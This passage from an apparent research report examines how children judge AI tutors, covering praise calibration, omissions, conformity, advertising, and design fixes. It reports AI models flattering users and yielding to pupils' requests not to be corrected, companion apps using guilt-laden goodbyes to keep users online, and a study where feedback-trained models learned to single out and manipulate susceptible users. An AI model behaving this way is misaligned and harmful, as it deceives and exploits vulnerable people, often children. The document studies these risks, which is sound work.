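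Asaba and colleagues tested whether the children just valued praise from someone who rarely gives it. They replaced the generous teacher with one who praised the three bad tracings and called the good ones "okay", so that both teachers gave equal amounts of praise. Of 23 four-year-olds, 17 (74%) still picked the tracing that the accurate teacher had praised, so they must have noticed whether the praise matched the quality of the work.

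The children's choice makes mathematical sense. Suppose there is an even chance that a piece of work is good, and a teacher praises 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the work is good once she has praised it:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If a teacher praises everything, both rates are 100%, so her praise carries no information and the chance that the work is good stays at 50%. Most overgenerous teachers are less extreme. If a teacher praises 90% of good work and 70% of bad work, her praise raises the chance only to 56%. When she withholds praise, the chance falls to 25%, which tells the pupil more than her praise does.

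### What a tutored child cannot see

The children in this experiment had three advantages over a child with an AI tutor. They could see whether Johnny's tracings followed the lines, and the researchers excluded any child who could not tell good tracings from bad. They also watched the teachers judge somebody else's work, and they could compare one teacher with another.

Whether children can judge the quality of their own work probably matters most. Suppose a pupil is trying to work out whether her tutor praises everything or is selective, praising 90% of good work and 10% of bad. The indiscriminate tutor is ten times as likely as the selective one to praise a piece she knows is bad, but only 1.1 times as likely to praise a piece she knows is good. She would need to see about 22 good pieces praised to learn as much as she would from seeing one bad piece praised. If she cannot tell which of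 her pieces are bad, she cannot use the most informative cases.

Constant praise might still make the pupil suspicious, but an adaptive tutor tends to choose questions she can mostly answer well. If nine in ten of her answers are good, a selective tutor will praise 82% of them, which is hard to distinguish from praising everything.

Because the children were watching Johnny, their feelings about their own work also played no part in the comparison. Asaba and colleagues point out that children often overestimate how well they have done, but say they don't know whether this would make it harder for a child to judge praise of her own work. A child who expects to have done well has little reason to find a compliment odd. She may also want encouragement more than an accurate verdict, whereas the children in the study had a reason to want accuracy, since the experimenter had told them to choose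 their best work to show their teacher. A child with a private tutor also can't compare what it says about her work with what it says about other children's, as she could with a teacher in a classroom.

### How well models' praise tracks quality

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how much praise models give and how much the user deserves, based on the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that person. For example, enthusiastic praise for simple arithmetic is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. They counted praise as excessive in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4, 29% from Qwen3 30B and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

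The models' praise barely tracked what users deserved, so users could learn little about their work from it. By the researchers' measure, GPT-5.4's users deserved almost 200 times as much praise in the most deserving tenth of cases as in the least deserving tenth, but they received only about four times as much. The exact ratio depends on how the researchers defined deserved praise, but the other models showed a similar pattern.

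People who rated GPT-5.4's replies found excessive praise in 50% of those about moral reasoning, but in only 3% of those about school-level maths problems and 1% of those about chemistry. History and literature essays are more like moral reasoning than maths, so if the pattern carries over, pupils will get the most inflated praise in the subjects where they can least easily check it. Pupils may also prompt such praise by asking for an opinion. Adding "What do you think?" to a message roughly doubled GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise, from 7% to 15%, and a pupil might naturally type that after pasting in an essay.

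Children have no clear standard to learn, because experienced teachers do not fully agree about what counts as excessive. Two American educators, each with more than 30 years in schools, independently judged some of the replies. Their agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Mild praise can also obscure a correction, because a student who reads only the praise will think she answered correctly. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* examined a model's feedback on statistics answers. The model sometimes wrote "Good work" to students who had not answered correctly, then reminded them to address every part of the question.

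### Kind tutors and children who need reassurance

When children cannot judge the work themselves, they seem to trust whoever is kind. Asaba and colleagues cite experiments by Lane and colleagues in which young children assumed that nice people were knowledgeable, and believed them even about things those people could not have seen. Preschoolers often put knowledge ahead of niceness when the two conflict, but in these experiments they had little information besides niceness. In studies by Boseovski and colleagues, even school-aged children tended to accept a positive verdict on someone's drawing or painting when several other people had given negative ones. The children knew nothing else about the picture. A pupil reading a tutor's comments on her essay is in much the same position, except that she hears only one verdict and it is about her.

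Overpraise can also do harm unrelated to misjudging the work. Asaba and colleagues cite an experiment by Brummelman and colleagues (2014) in which inflated praise had adverse effects on children with low self-esteem. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research linking praise for being clever to self-worth that depends on success, and praise for effort to greater persistence. The models they tested mostly praised the user's work, and seldom the person or the effort, so they mostly avoided the riskiest kind of praise but also gave little of the most useful kind.

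Children who lack confidence may be the most likely to ask a tutor not to tell them they are wrong. GPT-5.2 gave in to that request more often than to any other kind of pressure. A tutor with this weakness would leave misconceptions uncorrected mostly among pupils who already find correction hard to take, and those pupils would be the least inclined to question it.

### Adults prefer to hear that they are right

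Adults cannot reliably tell when an AI agrees with them too easily either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans whose average age was 38. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

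Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the experiments that compared the two kinds of AI directly, they also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were less willing to make amends. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

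Participants trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI and not a person, but it swayed their view of the dispute just as much. A label telling children that their tutor is a machine may therefore do little to protect them from sycophancy.

These were personal disputes, not schoolwork, and the replies expressed either clear approval or clear disapproval. The effect may be weaker for a pupil asking about fractions, because she can sometimes find out that the tutor was wrong, whereas no answer key can settle whether an apology is due or an essay is any good.

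No published experiment appears to have tested whether under-18s notice sycophancy in a chatbot, or whether they prefer it. The closest evidence is opinion. In the Education Week article *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026), Lee suggests that the effects of sycophancy could matter even more for the social development of children and teenagers. Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher in New York, says that pupils who use chatbots have become less willing to sort out problems with each other, though other things could explain what she has seen.

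Researchers could test this directly by having children work with two tutors whose initial answers are equally accurate, but one of which abandons a correct answer whenever the child objects. They could ask the children which tutor they would rather consult, both before and after showing them the correct answers. If children resemble the adults in Cheng and colleagues' study, they will prefer the tutor that gives way, at least until they see the correct answers. They will then change their minds if they resemble the preschoolers in the tracing experiment.

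### When a gentle answer is good teaching

Some of what these studies count as sycophancy may be sensible teaching. Research shows that feedback sometimes makes performance worse, and pupils say they want praise to keep them motivated. Kasneci and Kasneci allow for this by distinguishing a gentle correction from one that leaves the mistake unclear.

Their distinction between warmth and accuracy is valid, because a tutor can be both warm and accurate. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies were either warm and human-sounding or neutral and machine-like. This style had no detectable effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right, but whether the replies took their side had a large effect. A developer can therefore make a tutor less quick to agree while keeping its friendly tone. Making it sound colder would not stop it from misleading people.

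Praise can also be accurate. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing tutor called Writor, whose designers tried to avoid flattery by having it praise particular achievements and make slightly more suggestions than compliments. People who tried it liked its encouraging tone. Specific praise is easier for a pupil to check than "great job". If Writor praises her last sentence for summing up the paragraph, for example, she can reread it and see whether it does.

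Replies that mix comfort with correction are the hardest to judge, and they are also the ones the two judges in EduFrameTrap disagreed about. One practical test is whether the pupil could state the right answer after reading the reply. The pupil in the earlier example said that her notes favoured 1/3 and asked the tutor not to tell her she was wrong. "There are different ways of looking at it" would fail this test because she still wouldn't know the answer. "Lots of people think that, because thirds are bigger pieces. But three eighths together come to slightly more than one third, so have another look at your notes" is just as kind, and she would know that the answer is 3/8.

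## Can children notice when an AI tutor is steering them?

Children can notice some kinds of steering from about age six, but only if they already know what the tutor should have told them. They start to discount self-interested claims at about eight, yet most 11- and 12-year-olds still do not see that an advertisement is trying to change their minds. Noticing may not help much, since advertising still seems to sway young people who understand it. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments with people, robots and commercials, because researchers have hardly studied steering by AI tutors.

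Every tutor steers its pupils by choosing the next question and holding back answers, and they would learn little if it didn't. A tutor could go further and manipulate them through what it shows them, pressure to agree, or their attachment to it. None of these methods requires a false statement, so a pupil could check every answer and still miss the manipulation.

### What children infer from an omission

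When a helpful teacher leaves something out, children tend to conclude that there is nothing more to know. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 children aged four to six and a toy made of coloured pipes. The toy had a tube that squeaked when pulled, a light, a pad that played notes and a hidden mirror.

One group of children watched an experimenter say "This is how my toy works!" and make it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but she stopped right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her seemingly discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play with the toy.

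| What the child saw | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeak | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by a teacher | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Same demonstration, interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

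The children who had a full lesson found about 40% fewer of the other functions than the rest did. But their inference was reasonable. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the toy does only one thing. If it does, a helpful teacher will show that one thing. If it does more, there might be a 10% chance that she would still show only one. After a demonstration of one function, the chance that there are no others is:

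0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

Someone who knows nothing about the toy is as likely to find the squeak by accident in either case, so that discovery leaves the chance at 50%. An interrupted lesson is also weak evidence, because the teacher might have been about to show more.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing the experimenter teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that another child probably knows about as much as the child who is listening, so the same lesson should suit both.

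Children may draw the same inference from an AI tutor, because it seems knowledgeable and helpful and nobody interrupts it. A pupil whose tutor teaches one way of comparing fractions may assume there is only one. The girl whose tutor wrongly marked down her answer now gets easier questions, and may think they cover everything about fractions. Her tutor narrowed the lesson by mistake, but a company could do it on purpose, for example by building a history tutor that leaves out one side of a dispute.

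### When children mark a teacher down

By six or seven, children can rate a teacher lower for leaving out information. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes two experiments from 2014, led by psychologist Hyowon Gweon. In the first, children explored a toy until they had found everything it did. Some had a toy with four functions, while others had a similar-looking one that only wound up. A puppet teacher then showed a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism. Children who knew about the three missing functions rated the teacher much lower than children whose toy only wound up.

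In the second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of another toy. Children who had noticed him leaving things out explored this toy more thoroughly than those who had not. They had learned to make up for his omissions, as a pupil with a selective tutor needs to do.

In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba found that younger children need more help to notice when a teacher leaves something out. They showed children videos of two teachers who each demonstrated one function of a toy. One teacher's demonstration was complete because the toy had only that function. The other's was incomplete because the toy had four. On a scale from 0 to 20, six- and seven-year-olds rated the complete teacher about 15 and the incomplete one about 8, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds gave similar ratings, about 17 and 11, if they saw the complete teacher first. If they saw the incomplete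 teacher first, they rated both between 15 and 16.

The younger children seem to have had trouble imagining what the incomplete teacher could have done better. Watching a teacher name familiar objects correctly beforehand did not help them, so they needed an example of complete teaching, not just good teaching. When another group of four-year-olds saw both teachers before choosing the better one, 72% chose the complete teacher. The researchers excluded 34 of the 98 four- and five-year-olds in the main comparison for not giving a lower rating to a teacher who called a ball a cup, so these results come from the more capable children. Including the excluded children gave much the same pattern.

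Preschoolers can also consider why a teacher left something out. In Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon's *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, 34 children with an average age of five first saw an ideal teacher, then rated several incomplete ones. They rated a teacher who had shown everything she knew more highly than one who knew more and held it back. They also gave lower ratings to teachers who left out more, but their ratings did not depend on whether a teacher left out the toy's songs or its duller noises. If children judge AI tutors the same way, they will rate a tutor that omits the most important point as highly as one that omits a detail.

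School-age children can accept that a tutor should skip what a pupil already knows. In *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, Gweon, Shafto and Schulz showed 184 children toys with 20 buttons, only three of which worked. Children aged five to seven preferred a teacher who pressed every button when the learner was a beginner, but one who pressed only the working buttons when the learner already knew how such toys behaved. Four-year-olds had no clear preference.

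In all these experiments, the children knew what the toy did before they judged the teacher. A pupil usually doesn't know what her tutor has left out, and with only one tutor she may never see a more complete lesson. Like the children who played with the squeaking toy, she has no reason to suspect that she is missing anything.

Little research shows whether AI tutors narrow what children learn in this way. The nearest evidence is about recommendation algorithms, which choose what to show people on shopping and entertainment sites. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research suggesting that these algorithms can reinforce people's existing preferences and discourage exploration. A tutor that chose exercises based on how long they kept a pupil working could have a similar effect, and the pupil would notice only that she liked the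 exercises.

### Three robots and a wrong answer

People sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong because everyone else in the room has given it. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated this in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of his accomplices had all picked the same wrong line. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with three Nao robots as the accomplices. The robots answered aloud before the participant and sometimes then turned to look at the participant. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer.

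Of the 60 adults in the study, 20 took the test alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with the robots. The human accomplices made adults less accurate, but the robots did not. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, took it either alone or with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, where some of the researchers worked, children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. In the rounds where the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answers. If the children had chosen between the two wrong lines at random, about half would have matched.

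Children therefore lost about one right answer in eight because of the robots. They were no less accurate in the rounds where the robots answered correctly, so distraction does not explain the loss. The children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots, but Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots in the real world also belong to someone. An AI tutor on a school laptop similarly has the school's approval. The study did not test children with human accomplices, so it does not show whether robots sway children as much as classmates would.

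The line test measures only whether children will say something wrong. Some may have agreed aloud without believing it, like the children in *The Quest for Truth* who endorsed a claim they knew was false.

A pupil typing to a single tutor is under less pressure than a child sitting with three robots. Asch found that people resisted the group more when they wrote their answers privately, and that conformity fell sharply when even one other person disagreed with the group. But a tutor could introduce a group by telling a pupil that most of her classmates chose the other answer, or by adding simulated classmates who all agree. The robot experiment does not show whether children would conform to a group that exists only as text.

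### Asking who gains

A child might resist all these kinds of influence by asking what the informant has to gain. *You would say that* (Jarrett, 2005) describes how the psychologists Candice Mills and Frank Keil tested this with 60 children in three groups, with average ages of six, eight and ten. In one story, a boy runs a race for a prize and the result is unclear. Eight- and ten-year-olds were more likely to believe the boy if he said he had lost. Six-year-olds were more likely to believe him if he said he had won, because they assumed that someone who wants to win will win.

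At about the same age, children begin to expect people to lie to look good. In *Being honest won't pay*, 47% of seven-year-olds predicted that a character who had given away one cookie would claim to have given more. Five-year-olds did not yet expect such lies.

In the second experiment in *The Development of Cynicism*, Mills and Keil told children that a character's claim was false and asked whether it was a lie, a mistake or the result of bias the character was unaware of. Even six-year-olds tended to call a self-serving false claim a lie, but only the oldest children, in sixth grade (about 12), accepted bias as an explanation.

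Unintended bias is probably the explanation that best fits an AI tutor. The tutor has no prize to win, and its developer may not have meant to mislead anyone. But training that rewards approval can still bias its answers, as when a model learns to flatter. A nine-year-old who wonders whether the tutor is lying may correctly decide that it isn't, and then trust a biased answer. Children in the guessing game became wary of a partner that boasted of misleading them, but they wouldn't get that warning from a biased tutor.

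### Understanding an advertisement and resisting it

Research on advertising provides the best evidence about how children deal with a company's motives. In *Children's understanding of the selling versus persuasive intent of junk food advertising*, Carter, Patterson and colleagues (2011) showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12. Most children could say that advertisements are there to sell things by age seven or eight, and 90% could by 11 or 12. But only 40% of the oldest children understood that advertisements are also meant to persuade people by changing how they feel about a product.

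*Children's understanding of advertisers' persuasive tactics* (2011) found that this understanding grew between ages 8 and 12, with a marked increase at around age 10. Children generally understood celebrity endorsements earlier than product demonstrations. Demonstrations are the tactic that looks most like a lesson, so a tutor's sales pitch might be particularly hard for children to recognise.

Even children who recognise persuasion may not resist it. In *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments with participants aged 6 to 17. Pooling nine of these, they found that advertising for unhealthy products improved young people's attitudes to the products or brands, and that a better understanding of advertising did not protect against this effect. In one of the reviewed studies, 180 Belgian children aged 7 to 12 watched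 a cartoon containing a commercial for the Wii games console. The older children were better at identifying the commercial, but children's understanding of advertising had no significant relationship to how much they liked the brand.

Labels had a similarly limited effect on older teenagers. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, 15- to 18-year-olds were better at recognising sponsored posts that carried full disclosures, but their attitudes and intentions to buy did not change.

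One explanation is that children have the knowledge but do not use it when they need it. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* argues that modern advertising appeals to emotions and that children's immature cognitive abilities keep them from recalling what they know unless they get help. A pupil might be able to explain in class that a tutoring company wants her to keep subscribing, but not think of this when the tutor says it enjoys working with her.

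These findings may not fully apply to tutoring, because the experiments measured whether children liked a product, and a preference can't be checked against facts. A pupil who suspects that her tutor is biased about a historical event can look it up. But a slanted explanation lacks the cues, such as a jingle or logo, that could make her suspicious of an advertisement.

### Chatbots that talk like friends

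Children can become attached to machines. Vollmer and colleagues cite research in which people, particularly younger ones, became so attached to robots that they were distressed when someone mistreated one. Early adolescents may be especially open to such bonds, because they care a great deal about what their peers think and are still learning to judge what has a mind. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites research in which some young people, especially those under 15, described chatbots as friends similar to their human ones.

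Kim, Xie and Yang had 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged them to speak up. One chatbot talked like a friend, saying "I care" and "I've got your back". The other was kind but pointed out that AI does not experience feelings, and described what students generally find helpful. The adolescents rated each on a scale from 1 to 5.

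| Rating by adolescents | Friend-like chatbot | Plainly mechanical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Human-like | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Trustworthy | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Emotionally close | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Helpful | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Adolescents more often preferred the friend-like chatbot, and parents were more likely than their children to prefer the mechanical one. The two chatbots gave similar advice, so adolescents' greater trust in the friend-like one had little to do with the quality of its advice. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found both about equally helpful, but the average helpfulness ratings differ slightly more than the trust ratings. Some adolescents may have thought the friend-like chatbot gave better advice, which would make its manner even more influential.

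Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the mechanical one or liked both. Kim and colleagues think that adolescents who lack support from people may look for it elsewhere. The finding does not show that chatbots caused these problems.

The adolescents only read the conversations, so the study measures first impressions, not attachment. The student's words also differed slightly, from "Today was awful" in one conversation to "Today wasn't good" in the other, which may have made the first feel more emotional whatever the chatbot said. Still, Kim and colleagues cite a longer study in which people felt a stronger bond after a week with a friend-like chatbot than with a less friendly one.

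A friendly manner may help a nervous pupil to ask questions, and it is not manipulation. But it could lead pupils to trust a tutor more than its accuracy justifies, and a pupil who feels close to her tutor could be reluctant to contradict it or leave.

### Keeping users from saying goodbye

Some companion apps, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners, exploit this reluctance. De Freitas and colleagues tested six of them, including Replika and Character.ai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of the 1,200 replies the researchers analysed, the companion used one of six emotional tactics to keep the user talking. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others hinted at something the user would miss.

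In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these manipulative farewells increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger at the message, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. So some adults probably noticed the manipulation and still kept typing. De Freitas and colleagues did not test children, who may find it harder to leave or may ignore the message and close the app.

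Other methods are less obvious. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their AI companions ended every message with another question. When one user left for school, his companion told him it wanted to hear about his day once he had finished studying.

A good tutor also asks question after question, and may well ask a pupil to come back and report how a test went. The pupil can't tell from the wording alone whether the aim is to teach her or to keep her online. To find out, someone would need to know whether pupils learn anything in the extra time they spend online, and the pupil is badly placed to judge that.

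### How training can single out susceptible users

A model can learn to manipulate people even if its developer never planned it. Suppose a company trains a tutor on pupils' reactions to how it says goodbye. In this invented example, a plain goodbye scores 0. Begging the pupil to stay scores −1 with the 98 pupils in 100 who dislike it, and +5 with the other two, who are lonely and keep talking.

| What the tutor does | Average score per pupil |
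|---|---|
| Says a plain goodbye to everyone | 0 |
| Begs everyone to stay | 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 5 = −0.88 |
| Begs only the lonely pupils | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 5 = +0.10 |

Training would therefore favour begging only the lonely pupils, if the model can tell who they are. It often could, because a pupil may have written that nobody at school talks to her. In Kim and colleagues' study, adolescents with weaker relationships were more drawn to a chatbot that promised to be there for them, so the pupils who reveal their loneliness may also be more responsive to begging.

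Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, but companies do train models on real users' reactions. OpenAI did so with thumbs-up ratings, although the resulting model flattered users in general, not just susceptible ones.

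Comparing experiences with classmates would not help pupils much. If 2% of pupils are susceptible, a class of 30 will contain fewer than one on average, and everyone else will truthfully report that the tutor behaves well. An adult who read the conversations of 50 pupils chosen at random would have a 36% chance of missing every susceptible pupil (0.98⁵⁰). Where the law bans exploiting a child's age, someone still has to find a conversation in which the tutor did so before the ban can be enforced.

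### Has a school tutor done this?

There seems to be no documented case of a school's AI tutor manipulating pupils in any of these ways. The evidence about emotional farewells comes from companion apps, and many of the companies behind them make more money when people stay longer, through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. By contrast, a school that pays for a tutor wants its pupils to learn, although the company selling it might still cite heavy use as evidence that it works.

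The lack of documented cases is only weakly reassuring, because nobody appears to have tested school tutors the way De Freitas and colleagues tested AI companions. Their method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could simulate pupils of different ages, some of them lonely, have them say goodbye to a tutor several hundred times, and count how often it tried to keep them from leaving and whether it treated the lonely ones differently.

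Whether a product is a tutor or a companion also depends partly on how a child uses it. Most American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots, and Kim and colleagues count ChatGPT as a companion when young people use it to talk about their day or their feelings. A pupil who asks it for help with a group project and then mentions that her classmates ignored her has used it as both a tutor and a companion in the same conversation.

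## Can design make children better judges of their tutor?

Design can easily make children more suspicious of a tutor, but helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones is harder because they usually need something to check the answers against. Warnings, hedged answers and lessons about AI mostly affect how suspicious children are. Designs that give children a way to check answers look more promising, but researchers have hardly tested them on children with AI tutors.

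### Warning pupils that the tutor can be wrong

The simplest intervention is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, reports a test of one in autumn 2025 with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with a tutor that gave hints through a cartoon fox called Maddox. In each of seven classes, twelve randomly chosen pupils saw a pop-up saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other pupils saw a pop-up that only asked them to read his messages carefully.

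Warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per problem step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many mistakes they made or how long they took. The trial does not show whether the warning affected learning, because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test and the researchers did not report the scores. It also could not show whether warned pupils were better at catching errors, because the researchers had written all of Maddox's hints themselves and none was wrong.

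Oddly, pupils who had just heard that Maddox was fallible asked it for more help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some doubted a hint and wanted another to clarify it, or that the warning made pupils less sure of themselves. Neither reaction protects pupils much, because a pupil who checks a hint by asking the same tutor for another may get a second wrong hint.

Even if a warning made pupils object more often, it might not make them better judges. In the robot maths lessons, pupils who had not solved a problem flagged 64% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones, a d′ of 0.5. Suppose a warning made these pupils more willing to object without helping them identify wrong answers, and this raised both rates by half a standard deviation. They would then flag 81% of the wrong answers and 63% of the right ones, and their d′ would still be 0.5. In the actual lessons, pupils who had solved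 the problem flagged just as many wrong answers as those who had not, but far fewer right ones.

With a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time, the warned pupils would catch about 3 more mistakes in every 1,000 answers, but they would also wrongly flag about 190 more correct answers. Researchers who counted only the mistakes caught would conclude that the warning worked.

Something similar seems to happen with adults. *Inoculation* training shows people weakened examples of misinformation so that they will resist the real thing. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) cites a recent analysis that found this training made people more inclined to call things false, but no better at telling true from false.

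### Hedged answers and shorter answers

A tutor can also express doubt within its answers. The team that gave adults a faulty statistics chatbot has since tested two changes to such chatbots. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), one chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer and another gave shorter answers.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal of uncertainty needs to be more credible, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect mistakes involving a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. A careful reader can spot a fallacy without knowing the subject, so short answers probably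 help by leaving less text to read closely. They would help a pupil less with a wrong date or formula.

If a tutor hedges every answer, learners can't use the hedges to work out which answers are less reliable, just as they can't use praise for every piece of work to work out which pieces are good. A learner who knows some statistics can still check the step that looks doubtful to her, but a beginner can only believe everything a little less, so constant hedging may well help beginners least.

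A selective hedge would be much more useful. Suppose a tutor is wrong 2% of the time, and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers it would hedge 61 times, and 12 of those answers would be wrong. A hedged answer would have about a 20% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one less than 1%. A pupil who checked only the 61 hedged answers would find 12 of the 20 mistakes.

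To make a tutor hedge selectively, the developer needs some measure of how likely the model is to be right. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers linked the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began "I am not sure". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing.

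Li and colleagues' earlier experiment tested adults. Children may respond differently to hedging, since they are slow to give credit for admitting doubt. A seven-year-old may decide that a tutor that says "I'm not sure" is a bad tutor, and go back to one that never says it. Colour-coded confidence ratings might be easier for her to read, but she may then assume that every green answer is correct.

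### Practice with mistakes that children can see

Children can also learn to be careful by encountering mistakes. Orticio and colleagues had 60 children aged four to six judge statements about animals in an e-book. For half the children, all twelve statements were true. The other half heard four that were plainly false, such as "zebras have red and green stripes", next to pictures that showed the truth.

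The next chapter showed 20 aliens called zorpies, all wearing dark glasses, and stated that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses. Children could tap a zorpie to take its glasses off, and could check as many as they liked before deciding whether the statement was right. On average, children who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies, and those who had heard some false statements checked 6.6.

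In a second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard the statements presented as search results in different voices. The more false statements the children had heard, the more zorpies they checked. The older children adjusted their checking more sharply.

The statement about zorpies was always true, so neither experiment shows children catching a falsehood. Orticio and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how often children would have caught a false one. For example, if 2 of the 20 zorpies did not have three eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance.

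Nearly all of these children eventually accepted the true statement, whereas the warned pupils in the calculation above just became readier to say no. Most of the few children who rejected it had heard many false statements. Suspicious children checked because checking took one tap and gave reliable evidence. But it also took time, and some children looked under all 20 pairs of glasses even when every zorpie so far had been the same.

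The children did the zorpie task straight after the animal statements, so nobody knows how long their caution would have lasted. In adults, inoculation wears off within about two days unless something reinforces it. Orticio and colleagues also expect that mistakes children cannot detect would not affect how much they check. A tutor that makes a mistake about osmosis that its pupils never notice would therefore teach them to trust it, just as a perfect tutor would.

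### Does this still work when models make fewer obvious mistakes?

AI Puzzlers, the game that the University of Washington described, used a language model's mistakes. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose twelve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of problems designed to test AI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Children solved a puzzle themselves, then asked GPT-4o to solve it and explain its answer. In a later session, they typed hints to help the model.

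The children, some only six, expected the model to do well. One said AI "kind of knows everything". When the model failed a puzzle they had found easy, they laughed, and even those who could not yet read fluently saw that the grid was wrong. Mistakes in the written explanations were harder to spot. In one group, a boy thought the model had explained its answer correctly and only drawn it badly, until a girl pointed out that the explanation contradicted itself about the colour of the corners.

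Some children's conclusions were too broad. After watching the model give a different wrong answer each time, one boy called AI stupid and said it only got lucky. That was a fair description of GPT-4o on these puzzles, but a poor guide to its ability in spelling or history. Dangol reports in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* that children who play with such tools ask sharper questions about AI. The study did not test whether the children later questioned other AI systems more carefully, and all of them had already practiced discussing technology with researchers.

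A child who played the same game with one of the best models of 2026 would probably watch it solve most of the puzzles. Dangol and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3, which was about to come out, did better on them. Developers are most likely to have fixed the kind of mistake that a six-year-old can see at a glance. The child might then learn to check the AI less, since the children in the zorpie experiments checked least when everything they had heard was true.

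Teachers could keep an old model for this purpose, and AI Puzzlers already lets children choose between several models. But a pupil could reasonably object that the tutor on her laptop is newer. Teachers could instead plant mistakes, for example by giving a class ten replies in the tutor's style, two of them wrong, and asking pupils to find the errors before revealing them. This need not waste lesson time, because Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which pupils who corrected wrong solutions understood algebra better than those who studied only right ones.

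Choosing how many mistakes to plant is difficult. Children adjust to the error rate they meet, so practice in which a third of the answers are wrong could leave them far too suspicious of a tutor that is wrong 2% of the time. Planting mistakes at the true rate would give a class one mistake in every 50 replies, too few to practise on. The exercise would therefore have to teach pupils how to check and when checking is worth the trouble, and they would have to learn the tutor's real error rate separately.

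### Children who build their own chatbots

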